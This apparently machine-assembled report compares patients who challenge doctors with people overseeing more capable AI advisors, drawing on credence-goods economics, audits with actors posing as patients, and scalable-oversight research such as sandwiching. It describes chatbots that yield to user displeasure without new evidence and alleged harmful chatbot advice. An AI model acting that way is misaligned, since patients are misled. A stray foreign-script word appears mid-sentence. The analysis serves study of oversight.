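# What patients who question their doctors can teach about overseeing superhuman AI advisors

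## Advice from someone who knows more than you

Doctors usually know much more about medicine than their patients do. A doctor recommends a test, a drug or an operation, and the patient, who could seldom have worked out the recommendation alone, accepts it, questions it or turns it down. Economists, psychologists and doctors have long studied how that questioning affects the quality of care. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, both for the many people who ask chatbots about their health and for researchers who want to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In this report, the *advisor* is the more expert party, whether a doctor or an AI system, and the *lay supervisor* is the less expert party, who has to decide what to do with the advice.

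Tomás, a hypothetical patient, is 68 and has early-stage prostate cancer. His biopsy shows a slow-growing tumour that has not spread beyond the prostate, and a urologist who has never met him recommends radiation. Tomás also has advanced heart failure, and he saw radiation leave a friend diminished. He asks, "Do I have to do this now?"

Tomás comes, slightly altered, from Parsons's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, an article by a physician who studies how doctors choose treatments. In the original, Tomás's doctor has treated his heart for years and recommends regular monitoring from the start. Parsons compares him with Marcus, who has the same age and biopsy result but no other serious illness, and who cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated. Marcus chooses treatment, and both men choose well. Parsons cites a study of more than 82,000 men in which fewer than 3 in 100 died of prostate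 cancer within 15 years with either approach, although the cancer spread about twice as often in men who chose monitoring.

Suppose Tomás types his biopsy report into a chatbot, gets the same recommendation, and asks the same question. The系统 has only the text he entered and any records he has connected. It will answer his twentieth objection as readily as his first. If it stops recommending radiation as soon as he objects, he has no easy way to tell whether it changed its assessment because of his heart failure or because of his reluctance.

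### Four ways the advice can be wrong

Radiation might be the wrong advice for Tomás for any of four reasons, or for several at once:

1. Missing facts. The advisor does not know something about the person, such as the heart failure. What the lay supervisor knows and the advisor does not (symptoms, history, values) is *private information*.
2. Misjudged values. The advisor has the medical facts but is wrong about what the person cares about. Early prostate cancer is a *preference-sensitive decision*: the best answer depends on what the patient values, and medicine alone cannot supply it.
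3. Other incentives. The advisor gains more from one answer than from another. A clinic may earn more from radiation than from monitoring; a chatbot company may keep more customers if its product agrees with them.
4. An expert's mistake. The advisor is wrong about the medicine itself, having misread the biopsy, say, or relied on a trial that later work overturned.

Tomás can spot missing facts better than anyone because he knows them, but he also has to realise that they matter. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova (2026) interviewed for *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, describes someone who asks a chatbot which supplements help with constant tiredness. The reply will probably list iron, B12 and vitamin D without suggesting thyroid problems, sleep apnoea or depression as possible causes. The person may well snore every night and never think to mention it.

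*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system called AMIE that summarises the case to the patient and invites corrections before it offers any diagnosis, so the patient can see what it has missed. Access to medical records also helps. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect theirs to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A chart would show the heart failure, but it probably wouldn't mention the friend.

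The patient is the final authority on values and needs no medical training to judge them, provided somebody has told him that he has a choice. If the urologist only tells Tomás that he needs radiation, Tomás will mistake a judgement about what matters for a fact about tumours and see nothing to question.

Incentives are harder to assess. Tomás can ask how the clinic earns its money, and he can know in a general way that a company wants him back tomorrow, but he can rarely tell whether the incentive shaped a particular recommendation. Economists call this kind of service a *credence good* because the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it was needed or done well. If Tomás has the radiation and dies of heart failure at 75, he would very likely have died the same way without it, and his family will not be able to tell from the outcome whether the treatment was worth having.

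Laypeople are weakest when an expert makes a mistake. Tomás cannot reread the biopsy. He can notice indirect signs of error, such as an explanation that contradicts itself, an answer that changes when he asks again, or a second advisor who disagrees, but a fluent and consistent error shows none of these. People may overrate their ability to catch such errors. In May, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, asked American adults whether they could tell true health information from false. 56% felt confident about information from AI chatbots and 80% about information from a doctor. Among people who consult AI at least monthly, 69% felt confident judging its answers. Practice might explain the difference, or confident people might use chatbots more. The poll did not test whether respondents could tell true statements from false ones.

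### What a challenge can do

A *challenge* is any question, doubt, request or display of knowledge that a lay supervisor puts to an advisor, such as asking "Do I have to do this now?" or laying a printout about monitoring on the desk. A challenge may lead to a *review*, in which the advisor or another expert re-examines the decision. The lay supervisor may *override* the advice and make their own choice instead. Or the advisor may *yield*, changing the advice because of the challenge, with no new evidence.

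When a urologist agrees to monitor a tumour, the patient may not be able to tell whether the urologist has reconsidered the plan or just given in. If Tomás has just disclosed his heart failure, the urologist has a reason to reconsider. But if he has only frowned, the urologist has learned at most that he is reluctant. That reluctance may deserve weight when the decision depends on the patient's preferences, but it isn't evidence about the tumour.

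Many challenges to AI systems may convey little more than the user's displeasure. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of a year of ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared, found that when users disputed an answer about politics, 80% of the time they mostly asserted a view they already held. They asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations. Patients may do better, since they have symptoms and histories to report. When they offer nothing new, a system that changes its answer is yielding to their displeasure.

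Advice can be right or wrong for the person, and after a challenge it can change or stay, which gives four outcomes.

| | The advice changes | The advice stays |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | The challenge has spoiled a good decision | Same treatment; some time spent, and perhaps a patient who understands it better |
| The advice was wrong | The challenge has rescued the decision, if the new choice is better | The error survives |

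The average benefit of challenging an expert's advice depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much more likely the expert is to abandon wrong advice than right advice. We can therefore learn very little about this benefit from how often patients change their doctors' minds, unless we also know whether the original advice was right.

Wrong advice that nobody challenges has the same result as wrong advice that survives a challenge. Tanatarova describes two lawsuits against OpenAI that allege something like this. A Florida man claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, claims that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

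### How AI compares with doctors, and how many people ask it

On written and simulated cases, the best AI systems of late 2026 diagnose better than general doctors. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's system, a panel of cooperating AI agents, correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. The cases fell outside any specialties those doctors had, and a real hospital would have sent such cases to a team.

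*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary care. The researchers wrote 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish and let each advisor question the simulated patient before committing to a diagnosis and a plan. The advisors were eight physicians, four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a commercial product whose maker employs most of the researchers. Physician reviewers then rated the plans.

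| Advisor | Main diagnosis correct | Treatment score (0–100) | Treatment plans rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 61.2 | 26.3% |

The researchers' employer has an obvious interest in Doctorina scoring well. It has less interest in its competitors scoring well, and they also scored higher than the physicians, though Gemini's treatment score was only slightly higher.

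Parsons argues that doctors remain better at deciding what to do once the diagnosis is clear. The treatment column is evidence against that as a general claim, but doctors may still be better at fitting a plan to a particular patient. Invented cases can't rule this out, because the patients have only the wishes written into the case, and a plan can earn full marks without suiting anyone in particular. A study of real patients gives this narrower claim some support. Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients chat with AMIE, which ran on a 2025 model, before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. Blinded assessors found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had met the patients and knew their own clinic.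 They had also received AMIE's transcript, with its list of possible diagnoses, before each visit, so the comparison may overstate how well they diagnose on their own.

Medical AI performs unevenly across tasks and products. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis, the list of possible causes that a doctor draws up early on. Someone typing first symptoms into a phone needs that list. Tanatarova reports a Northwestern Medicine study in which none of ten apps for detecting skin cancer in photographs met the benchmarks for accuracy.

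The Polish cases also give a first idea of how well disagreement between advisors exposes an expert's mistake. All five AI systems named the correct diagnosis in 70 cases and all five missed it in eight, so they must have disagreed in the other 72. If a patient had checked Doctorina's answers against the other four models, at least one of them would have had the right answer in 19 of the 27 cases Doctorina got wrong, which would have given the patient a warning. But the patient would also have met disagreement in 53 cases where Doctorina was right. A human second opinion would seldom have helped in the eight cases that every system missed, because in seven of them every physician who saw the case was wrong too. When advisors share mistakes like this, known as *correlated errors*, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

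Many people already ask AI about their health, though these questions remain unsettled. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in June 2026 that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter do so to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. KFF puts monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. In the Rutgers University panel, health was the main subject of one in ten ChatGPT conversations, more than any other subject, and 49% of participants had at least one conversation that touched on it. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported in January that more than 40 million people worldwide consult ChatGPT about health each day. Still, KFF found in March that more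 American adults had sought health advice from a doctor in the past year (80%) than from AI (32%).

### Practising on models that already know more

Tomás faces a small version of a general problem in AI safety. Developers shape today's models largely through human feedback. People rate the models' answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This method works less well when raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds right. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

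In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise alignment early, on models that outperform some group of people at some task. Cotra's opening example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, which had been trained on so much text about illness that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default it did not, because it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

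Cotra wanted tasks that can't be scored automatically. A Go program can learn from wins and losses without anyone judging its moves, but health advice has no such score, so people have to judge it at some point. The argument for starting in 2021 was largely that fields advance by building prototypes, and that it would be better for researchers to encounter serious failures while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe and there was time to study them.

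The experimental design is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability at the task falls between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to reach the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra suggested helping them by having models explain technical terms, dividing problems among many people, and training the human judges. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the idea into a protocol and reported a first small experiment. Under the full protocol, the non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are convinced that it performs well. Only then do the experts mark the result. The aim is a technique dependable enough that this marking is no longer needed.

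Bowman and colleagues, who kept medicine as their example, asked whether a group of non-clinicians could get a language model to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The non-clinicians might, for instance, ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stayed consistent and were supported by consistent evidence. The researchers noted that this might not always work. A model that makes the same mistake every time would pass the test.

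Doctors were the obvious people to grade such an experiment when Cotra and Bowman wrote, but they are a less obvious choice now that several models outscore them, at least on written cases. Medicine has other ways to find out who was right. Nkansah and colleagues set a reference diagnosis for each invented case, and Brodeur and colleagues read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. Neither method would settle whether Tomás should have radiation, because a chart can confirm his diagnosis but not how much he minded the treatment.

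## When a challenge helps: the arithmetic and the economic theory

Whether questioning an advisor improves decisions depends on five probabilities. Suppose a decision has one right answer, which the advisor recommends with probability *p*. The lay supervisor challenges wrong advice with probability *h* (a hit) and right advice with probability *f* (a false alarm). Challenging wrong advice leads to the right decision with probability *r*, and challenging right advice leads to a wrong decision with probability *b*.

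A share 1 − *p* of the advice is wrong. The supervisor challenges a fraction *h* of that share, and a fraction *r* of those challenges succeed, which adds (1 − *p*)*hr* right decisions. The same steps for right advice give a loss of *pfb*. The net gain is

(1 − p)hr − pfb

and it is positive when

h/f > [p/(1 − p)] × (b/r).

The left side measures the supervisor's judgement by how many times more likely they are to object to wrong advice than to right advice. The right side is the odds that the advice was right, multiplied by how likely a challenge is to spoil right advice relative to how likely it is to fix wrong advice. This is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

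Over 1,000 decisions with *p* = 0.9, *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, the supervisor makes 240 challenges, 180 to good advice and only 60 to bad. The supervisor is a decent judge, three times as likely to object when the advice is bad as when it is good, but good advice is nine times as common.

If the advisor always yields, every challenge to right advice spoils it (*b* = 1), and every challenge to wrong advice replaces it with the supervisor's preference, which we assume is right half the time (*r* = 0.5). The challenges then correct 30 decisions and spoil 180. If the advisor instead reviews its advice carefully, correcting 60% of the wrong advice it re-examines and spoiling 2% of the right advice, the same challenges correct 36 decisions and spoil about 4.

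| Response to a challenge | Right before | Rescued | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields, p = 0.9 | 900 | 30 | 180 | 750 |
| Careful review, p = 0.9 | 900 | 36 | 3.6 | 932.4 |
| Always yields, p = 0.99 | 990 | 3 | 198 | 795 |
| Careful review, p = 0.99 | 990 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 989.6 |

With the better advisor, the same careful review does slight harm. The advisor makes only ten errors, and the supervisor challenges six of them, along with 198 pieces of right advice. The review corrects 60% of the challenged errors, or 3.6 on average, but overturns 2% of the challenged right advice, or about 4. For the careful review to help at *p* = 0.9, *h*/*f* must exceed only 0.3, so even a supervisor who objected at random would do some good. At *p* = 0.99 it must exceed 3.3, and this supervisor's ratio is 3.

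At these rates, an advisor that always yields when challenged does harm if its advice is right more than 60% of the time. In the Polish primary-care cases, all five AI systems named the main diagnosis more than 60% of the time, and the physicians did so slightly less than 60% of the time.

Even an objection the supervisor cannot explain is evidence that the advice may be wrong. In the first example, 10% of all advice is wrong, compared with 25% of challenged advice. That is a good reason for the advisor to recheck challenged advice, but not to switch, since the advice is still right three times out of four. Patients who frown may be more likely to have a reason they have not mentioned, and the urologist can ask.

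The stakes of rescuing and spoiling a decision are seldom equal. If a rescue gains *G* and a spoiled decision loses *C*, the right side of the condition is multiplied by *C*/*G*. The review at *p* = 0.99 then breaks even when *G* is 1.1 times *C*, so it is easily worth having if a rescue prevents a missed cancer and a spoiled decision means a week's delay. With the advisor that always yields at *p* = 0.9, challenges break even when *G* is six times *C*. Unequal stakes can also count against challenging, because a patient who talks a doctor out of a needed blood thinner loses far more than another gains by refusing a useless vitamin. Reviews also take time, and at *p* = 0.9 the supervisor triggers about seven of them for each decision gained.

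The rates also depend on why the advice is wrong. If it is wrong because Tomás hasn't mentioned his heart failure, *r* may be close to 1 once he does. If the urologist has misread the biopsy, *h* falls towards *f*, and *r* depends on whether anyone takes a fresh look at the slide. If the clinic recommends radiation because it is profitable, asking the same clinic to reconsider may achieve nothing, because its incentive hasn't changed.

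Economists have concentrated on that last case and on an effect the formula leaves out. In the formula, *p* is fixed before the supervisor speaks, but in practice an advisor who expects questions may give different advice from the start.

### Advisors with something to sell

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the patient) relies on an agent (the doctor) who knows more and may want something else. Gaynor (1994), in *Issues in the Industrial Organization of the Market for Physician Services*, explains that a doctor can exploit this position by recommending services that a fully informed patient would refuse, or by skimping on diagnostic effort, which the patient cannot see. Insurance makes both easier because the patient pays only a small part of the bill.

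Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, unified the scattered literature on credence goods in one model. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive treatment fixes both. The expert diagnoses the problem, recommends a treatment and sends a bill. The expert can undertreat (the cheap treatment for a major problem), overtreat (the expensive treatment for a minor one) or overcharge (the cheap treatment at the expensive price). Customers notice undertreatment because the problem persists, but overtreatment fixes the problem, so they have no reason to complain.

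Honest advice can survive in this market under conditions that sound mild. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that customers are all alike and that whoever makes the diagnosis also provides the treatment. They also assume that either customers can verify which treatment they received or the law holds experts liable when a cheap treatment fails. If customers can verify the treatment, an expert who earns the same margin on both treatments gains nothing by lying, and customers who know the prices and costs can see which experts have a reason to lie. Experts therefore do best by setting equal margins and telling the truth. If customers cannot verify the treatment but experts are liable, charging the same price for both treatments removes the temptation to overcharge.

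So the customer needs no medical knowledge to keep the expert honest, only knowledge of how the expert earns money. Tomás would need to know how much the clinic makes on radiation and on monitoring, and the clinic is unlikely to post either figure.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves think medicine fits the conditions badly. Many treatments fail by chance, so a failure does not prove that the doctor undertreated, and a court cannot measure pain. A patient under anaesthetic cannot watch the operation, and an insured patient has less reason to mind an unnecessary one. When neither verification nor liability works, every expert in the model provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. If customers do not value a cure highly enough to accept those terms, the market collapses.

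A challenge can restore some of the missing verification. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the familiar advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. They also mention the taxi passenger who names a route, which shows the driver that the passenger would notice a detour. Both customers make cheating riskier, even though neither has caught anyone doing it.

In health economics the corresponding idea is *physician-induced demand*. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, defines this strictly as a doctor steering a patient's demand against the doctor's own view of the patient's interests. Honest mistakes do not count, nor does persuading a reluctant patient to accept something they need. The models assume that extra care brings the doctor income but that pushing it also harms the doctor, for example through a bad conscience, lost patients or a damaged reputation. The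 doctor pushes until the harm from one more unnecessary service would equal the income from it. If informed patients are harder to push, they should receive less unnecessary care.

The hypothesis applies less widely than its fame suggests. *The physician-patient relationship as a game of strategic information transmission* limits the standard version to expensive treatments that cure several conditions equally well but are worth their price for only some of them. The hypothesis is also hard to test. Early researchers compared areas with many and few doctors, and took heavier use of care where there were more doctors as a sign of inducement. Johnson describes how Dranove and Wehner refuted this method by applying it to obstetricians and finding that a greater supply of them appeared to cause more births.

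Gruber and Owings provided better evidence by studying the fall in American fertility between 1970 and 1982. As births fell, obstetricians performed more caesareans, which paid better than vaginal deliveries. Johnson reports that this replaced about 10% of their income. So doctors respond to money, though Johnson calls the effect modest. *Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000) rejects the stronger theory that doctors create whatever demand they need to reach a target income.

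### Patients who expect a biased recommendation

The simplest induced-demand models give the patient little to do. In Dranove's *Demand Inducement and the Physician/Patient Relationship* (1988), the patient weighs each recommendation against the doctor's reputation, and is more likely to consent if the doctor seldom recommends unnecessary treatment. The doctor knows this and recommends unnecessary treatment only up to the point where the extra revenue balances the business lost through a worse reputation. How much unnecessary treatment the doctor recommends depends on the price, the benefit of the treatment and how well the patient can diagnose the problem alone.

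Xiang (2019), in *Physicians as Persuaders*, built a newer model of this kind and fitted it to Chinese insurance claims. The doctor cares about the patient's welfare and the fee. Only the doctor learns how much surgery would help this patient, but the patient knows what the doctor gains from surgery and how the doctor decides when to recommend it. The patient agrees only if surgery is worth its cost, on average, for people who receive that recommendation. Xiang calls this the obedience constraint.

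An invented example shows how the constraint works. Suppose the benefit of surgery is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and surgery costs the patient 60 in money and trouble. If patients knew their own benefit, the 40% with a benefit above 60 would have surgery. The fee is worth 50 to the doctor, who would therefore like to operate on anyone whose benefit exceeds 10. But the average benefit among those patients is 55, less than the cost, so patients who understood this would refuse. The doctor does best by recommending surgery to everyone whose benefit exceeds 20, because their average benefit is exactly 60, which is just enough for them to agree.

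In the example, 80% of patients have surgery, twice as many as should but fewer than the 90% who would if patients believed everything. Nobody ever challenges the doctor, because the doctor has already allowed for the refusals that worse advice would provoke. The patients' willingness to refuse therefore spares one in ten of them an operation, although for those who do have surgery the advice is worth nothing on average. A researcher who counted challenges would find none and might mistakenly conclude that these patients were completely deferential.

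Better insurance weakens this protection. If it cuts the patient's cost from 60 to 55, the doctor can recommend surgery to everyone above 10. The share of patients who have surgery they would have declined with full information then rises from 40% to 45%. Xiang's model also implies that doctors respond more strongly to a rise in fees when their patients are better insured. It further implies that as the price gap between surgery and drugs widens, surgery becomes more common at first and then less common. Doctors cannot mislead patients who know everything they know, even if the doctors' incentives stay the same.

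Xiang tested the model on neck arthritis, where surgery is usually optional. After a policy change raised what doctors earned from surgery relative to other treatment, patients had surgery nearly three times as often, with no clear change in readmissions within 30 days. The effect was 1.5 times as large for better-insured patients. In the fitted model, 8% of patients have surgery, and almost half of those would have declined it if they had known as much as their doctors. Xiang observed the increase in the claims data but inferred the "almost half" from the model, since nobody told the patients what their doctors knew and then let them choose again.

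Knowledgeable patients might also protect other patients. Gaynor describes a simulation by Rochaix in which a fairly small number of informed patients forced doctors to serve all their patients better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, could look for this effect in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They offered half the patients of some doctors a chatbot to consult before their visits. Those doctors' other patients received the same care as patients of doctors outside the chatbot group. But only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so perhaps one in twelve of these doctors' patients had consulted it, which may have been too few to change a doctor's habits.

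### Asking someone else

A patient who cannot judge a recommendation can take the same symptoms to another doctor. *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) models how this option changes the market. Customers know only their symptoms, and each diagnosis takes time and money. Experts must fix the problem, but customers cannot tell which treatment they received. If a diagnosis takes little enough of both time and money, experts specialise in either minor or major problems, and competition holds their prices down to cost. Customers go first to an expert in minor problems, who has no reason to exaggerate because a customer diagnosed with a major problem will go elsewhere for treatment.

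In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, a diagnosis is cheap enough if it costs less than the difference between the two treatment costs, multiplied by the chance that the problem is minor. If the treatments cost 100 and 1,000 and the problem is minor 70% of the time, the limit is 630. Honesty in this market requires everyone with a major problem to pay for two diagnoses. Gaynor compares this to general practitioners diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. If Tomás asks his heart doctor, he is asking someone who earns nothing from radiation.

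The same market can settle into a less honest pattern, in which experts sometimes exaggerate and customers sometimes reject an expensive recommendation and try a second expert. Experts limit their exaggeration because they fear losing customers. Price competition should break this pattern, since an expert can win customers by offering honest minor repairs for less. Even so, Gaynor thinks the pattern may persist in medicine, because insured patients gain little from shopping around. When diagnosis is expensive, Wolinsky expects reputation to restrain experts more than customers' searching does.

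Later models are less encouraging about second opinions. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) assumes that a good diagnosis takes effort that the customer cannot observe. Experts have less reason to make that effort when they compete on price for customers who collect several opinions. Each opinion may then be less reliable than a single one would have been, so *p* falls for every customer.

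*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) adds repeat visits. Some experts are honest and others are opportunists, and returning to the first expert costs less than finding a new one. Opportunists overtreat minor problems and undertreat serious ones. For a serious problem, they sell a cheap repair first so that the customer comes back when it fails and pays for the expensive one. A customer who has learned to suspect only large bills will miss this undertreatment.

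Xu and colleagues also find that customers can be worse off when more of the experts are honest. Customers accept recommendations more readily in such a market, which makes cheating more profitable for the remaining opportunists. In the formula, a higher *p* can lower *h*. Customers do better if a new expert can see what earlier ones diagnosed.

Patients can also test a doctor by refusing treatment. In Fong, Liu and Meng's *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (2018), customers monitor a single expert's honesty by turning down the service and seeing how much they suffer without it. Few patients would want to test a cancer diagnosis this way, and a second opinion is a less harmful check.

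### Rates that theory cannot supply

These models can show whether a rate should rise or fall, but not how large it is in a real clinic. Gaynor wrote in 1994 that economists knew "relatively little, in a quantitative sense" about self-interested medical advice. Twenty years later Johnson pointed to the same obstacle, which is that researchers can see what care a patient received but not what care the doctor thought best.

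Even the chatbot experiment, which has good data, measured how many decisions changed but not how many improved. Access to the chatbot cut the share of patients who received any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the prescriptions patients no longer received would have been appropriate. More changes do not necessarily mean better care. In the example with *p* = 0.9, the advisor that always yields changes 240 recommendations and leaves patients worse off, while the careful review corrects or spoils only about 40 decisions and leaves them better off.

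The chatbot in the Chinese hospital also partly shaped the patients' doubts. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) suggests that generative AI might weaken experts' hold over their customers, but AI companies have interests too. When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it attached a caution 88% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug could bring a lawsuit and an unnecessary test probably would not. A chatbot that warns about nearly every antibiotic will prompt patients to question the ones they need as well as the ones they don't, so *f* rises along with *h*.

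To tell rescued decisions from spoiled ones, researchers have to know the right answer before the visit. In *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2010) trained students to pose as patients with mild symptoms that did not merit antibiotics, and found that one informed remark cut prescriptions from 64% to 39%. Since none of the students needed the drug, their visits provide evidence about *r* but not *b*.

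## Field experiments with actors posing as patients

The students whom Currie and colleagues sent to doctors were *standardised patients*, trained actors who present the same scripted case to many doctors, usually without revealing that they are acting. Researchers know the right treatment for the case in advance. They also choose at random which actors ask a question or make a request, so if those actors are treated differently, the most likely reason is what they said. Records of real visits rarely offer either advantage. Patients who question their doctors may be sicker, more anxious or better educated than patients who don't, and any of these differences could affect their treatment.

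The design comes from research on discrimination, in which matched testers who differ in race, for example, apply for the same jobs. It works only if the actors behave alike in every way except the one being tested. Currie and colleagues gave their students nine hours of training, taught them to deliver their complaint in about 22 seconds, and sent them on five practice visits with hidden recorders. The students knew what the experiment was about, so those who were going to challenge the doctor might have acted differently from the start. The researchers therefore compared how doctors treated the students before the challenge and found no significant differences.

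### One question about antibiotics

The students, aged 18 to 22, described two days of tiredness, a slight fever, dizziness and a sore throat. Official Chinese guidelines allowed antibiotics only when symptoms and blood or urine tests confirmed a bacterial infection, and these symptoms were too vague to meet that standard. In a first round of 229 visits in two cities and a rural county, the students didn't mention antibiotics, and doctors prescribed them in 62% of the visits.

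In the cities, students who received a prescription then asked for a second one for an absent sister with similar symptoms. Doctors agreed 85% of the time in one city and 47% in the other. The researchers left this request out in the countryside, where doctors see fewer patients and might have noticed several strangers making it. The doctors had a financial incentive to prescribe. Drug sales brought in more than half of hospital revenue, and drug companies paid some doctors kickbacks of up to 20% of a prescription's value.

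For the second round, the researchers recruited eight students and matched them in four pairs by sex, height and weight. Each pair visited 16 doctors, with the second student asking for the same doctor two hours after the first. The researchers used random numbers to assign who would play the informed patient and who would go in first. After the physical examination, the informed student mentioned having read online that people with a simple cold or flu should not take antibiotics, and asked whether that was correct. Whatever the doctor replied, the student just nodded. The other student did not raise the subject.

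| | Said nothing | Showed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Received an antibiotic | 64% | 39% |
| Received three or more drugs | 65% | 47% |
| Average drug spending, including the sister's | 145.81 RMB | 105.84 RMB |
| Doctor volunteered information on side effects | 0% | 6% |
| Doctor replied politely when thanked | 73% | 57% |

If the question never caused a doctor to prescribe, it prevented about four in ten of the unneeded antibiotic prescriptions (25 out of every 64). That is a rough estimate of *r*, the chance that challenging wrong advice leads to the right decision, and it is high for a challenge that took a few seconds and cited only the internet. Doctors still wrote the other six in ten, although the student had just told them, correctly, that the drug was inappropriate. The student spoke before the doctor had recommended anything, and a doctor who has already announced a plan may be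 slower to change it.

Doctors gave the informed students better treatment but were less polite to them. The informed students were also significantly less willing to recommend the doctor to their own parents. This is more striking because doctors prescribed more antibiotics when the students kept quiet, and the students knew that antibiotics were wrong for them, so they should have thought worse of those doctors. The gain in information about side effects amounts to about four visits, and it came entirely from senior doctors. Senior and junior doctors did not differ significantly in how much the question reduced their prescribing.

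It is less clear why the question worked. A doctor who prescribes for profit might have worried that the patient could recognise an unnecessary sale, as the theory of induced demand predicts. A doctor who prescribes to please patients would have learned that this one did not want antibiotics, and a doctor who had forgotten the guideline would have been reminded of it. Currie, Lin and Meng tried to separate money from patient demand in a later audit, *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China* (2014), in which some patients removed the doctor's financial incentive by saying they would buy the drugs elsewhere. They concluded that financial incentives were the main cause of the overprescribing, at least for young and healthy patients.

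A real patient with a bacterial throat infection could have asked the same question as the students and gone home without an antibiotic they needed. To measure how often questioning a doctor causes this harm, researchers have to give some actors cases that doctors would probably treat correctly if not questioned.

### Asking for an antidepressant

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, used two illnesses, one that clearly called for treatment and one for which drugs were of doubtful use. They wanted to settle an argument about advertising prescription drugs to the public, which only the United States and New Zealand allow (Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi, 2023, *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*). American regulators relaxed their rules in 1997, and companies spent almost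 $20 billion on such advertising over the next nine years (Kravitz and Halpern, 2006, *Direct-to-Consumer Drug Ads, Patient Autonomy, and the Responsible Exercise of Power*). Critics said the advertisements sent people to their doctors for drugs they did not need, while defenders said the advertisements brought in people whose illnesses would otherwise have gone untreated.

The actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York, between May 2003 and May 2004. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Successfully Pushing Paxil on Television* (2005) describes the two characters they played. One was a 48-year-old divorced woman with major depression, who had felt down for a month, had lost interest in everyday activities and had little energy. The other, also divorced, was 45 and had adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction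 to a stressful event. She felt tired and stressed, and for a few weeks had had trouble falling asleep three or four nights a week. Each also complained of a sore wrist or back.

A third of the actors asked for Paxil, a brand of antidepressant, and said they had seen it advertised on television. Another third mentioned a television programme about depression and asked whether some medicine might help. The rest made no request. Each doctor saw one actor portraying each illness, and the two never made the same type of request. The researchers spread the visits over several months to avoid detection, but doctors still suspected an actor 13% of the time.

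For major depression, the researchers counted care as minimally acceptable if the doctor offered at least one of the following: an antidepressant, a mental-health referral, or a follow-up visit within two weeks.

| | No request | General request | Request for Paxil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression: minimally acceptable care | 56% | 98% | 90% |
| Major depression: antidepressant prescribed | 31% | 76% | 53% |
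| Adjustment disorder: antidepressant prescribed | 10% | 39% | 55% |

Almost half of the actors portraying major depression received inadequate care when they made no request, and a general request for medication nearly eliminated the problem. For actors portraying adjustment disorder, the same request nearly quadrupled the prescribing of antidepressants, which were probably unnecessary. In NIH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005), Kravitz said that no evidence supported antidepressants for adjustment disorder, though he called prescribing them in these cases "at the margin of clinical appropriateness."

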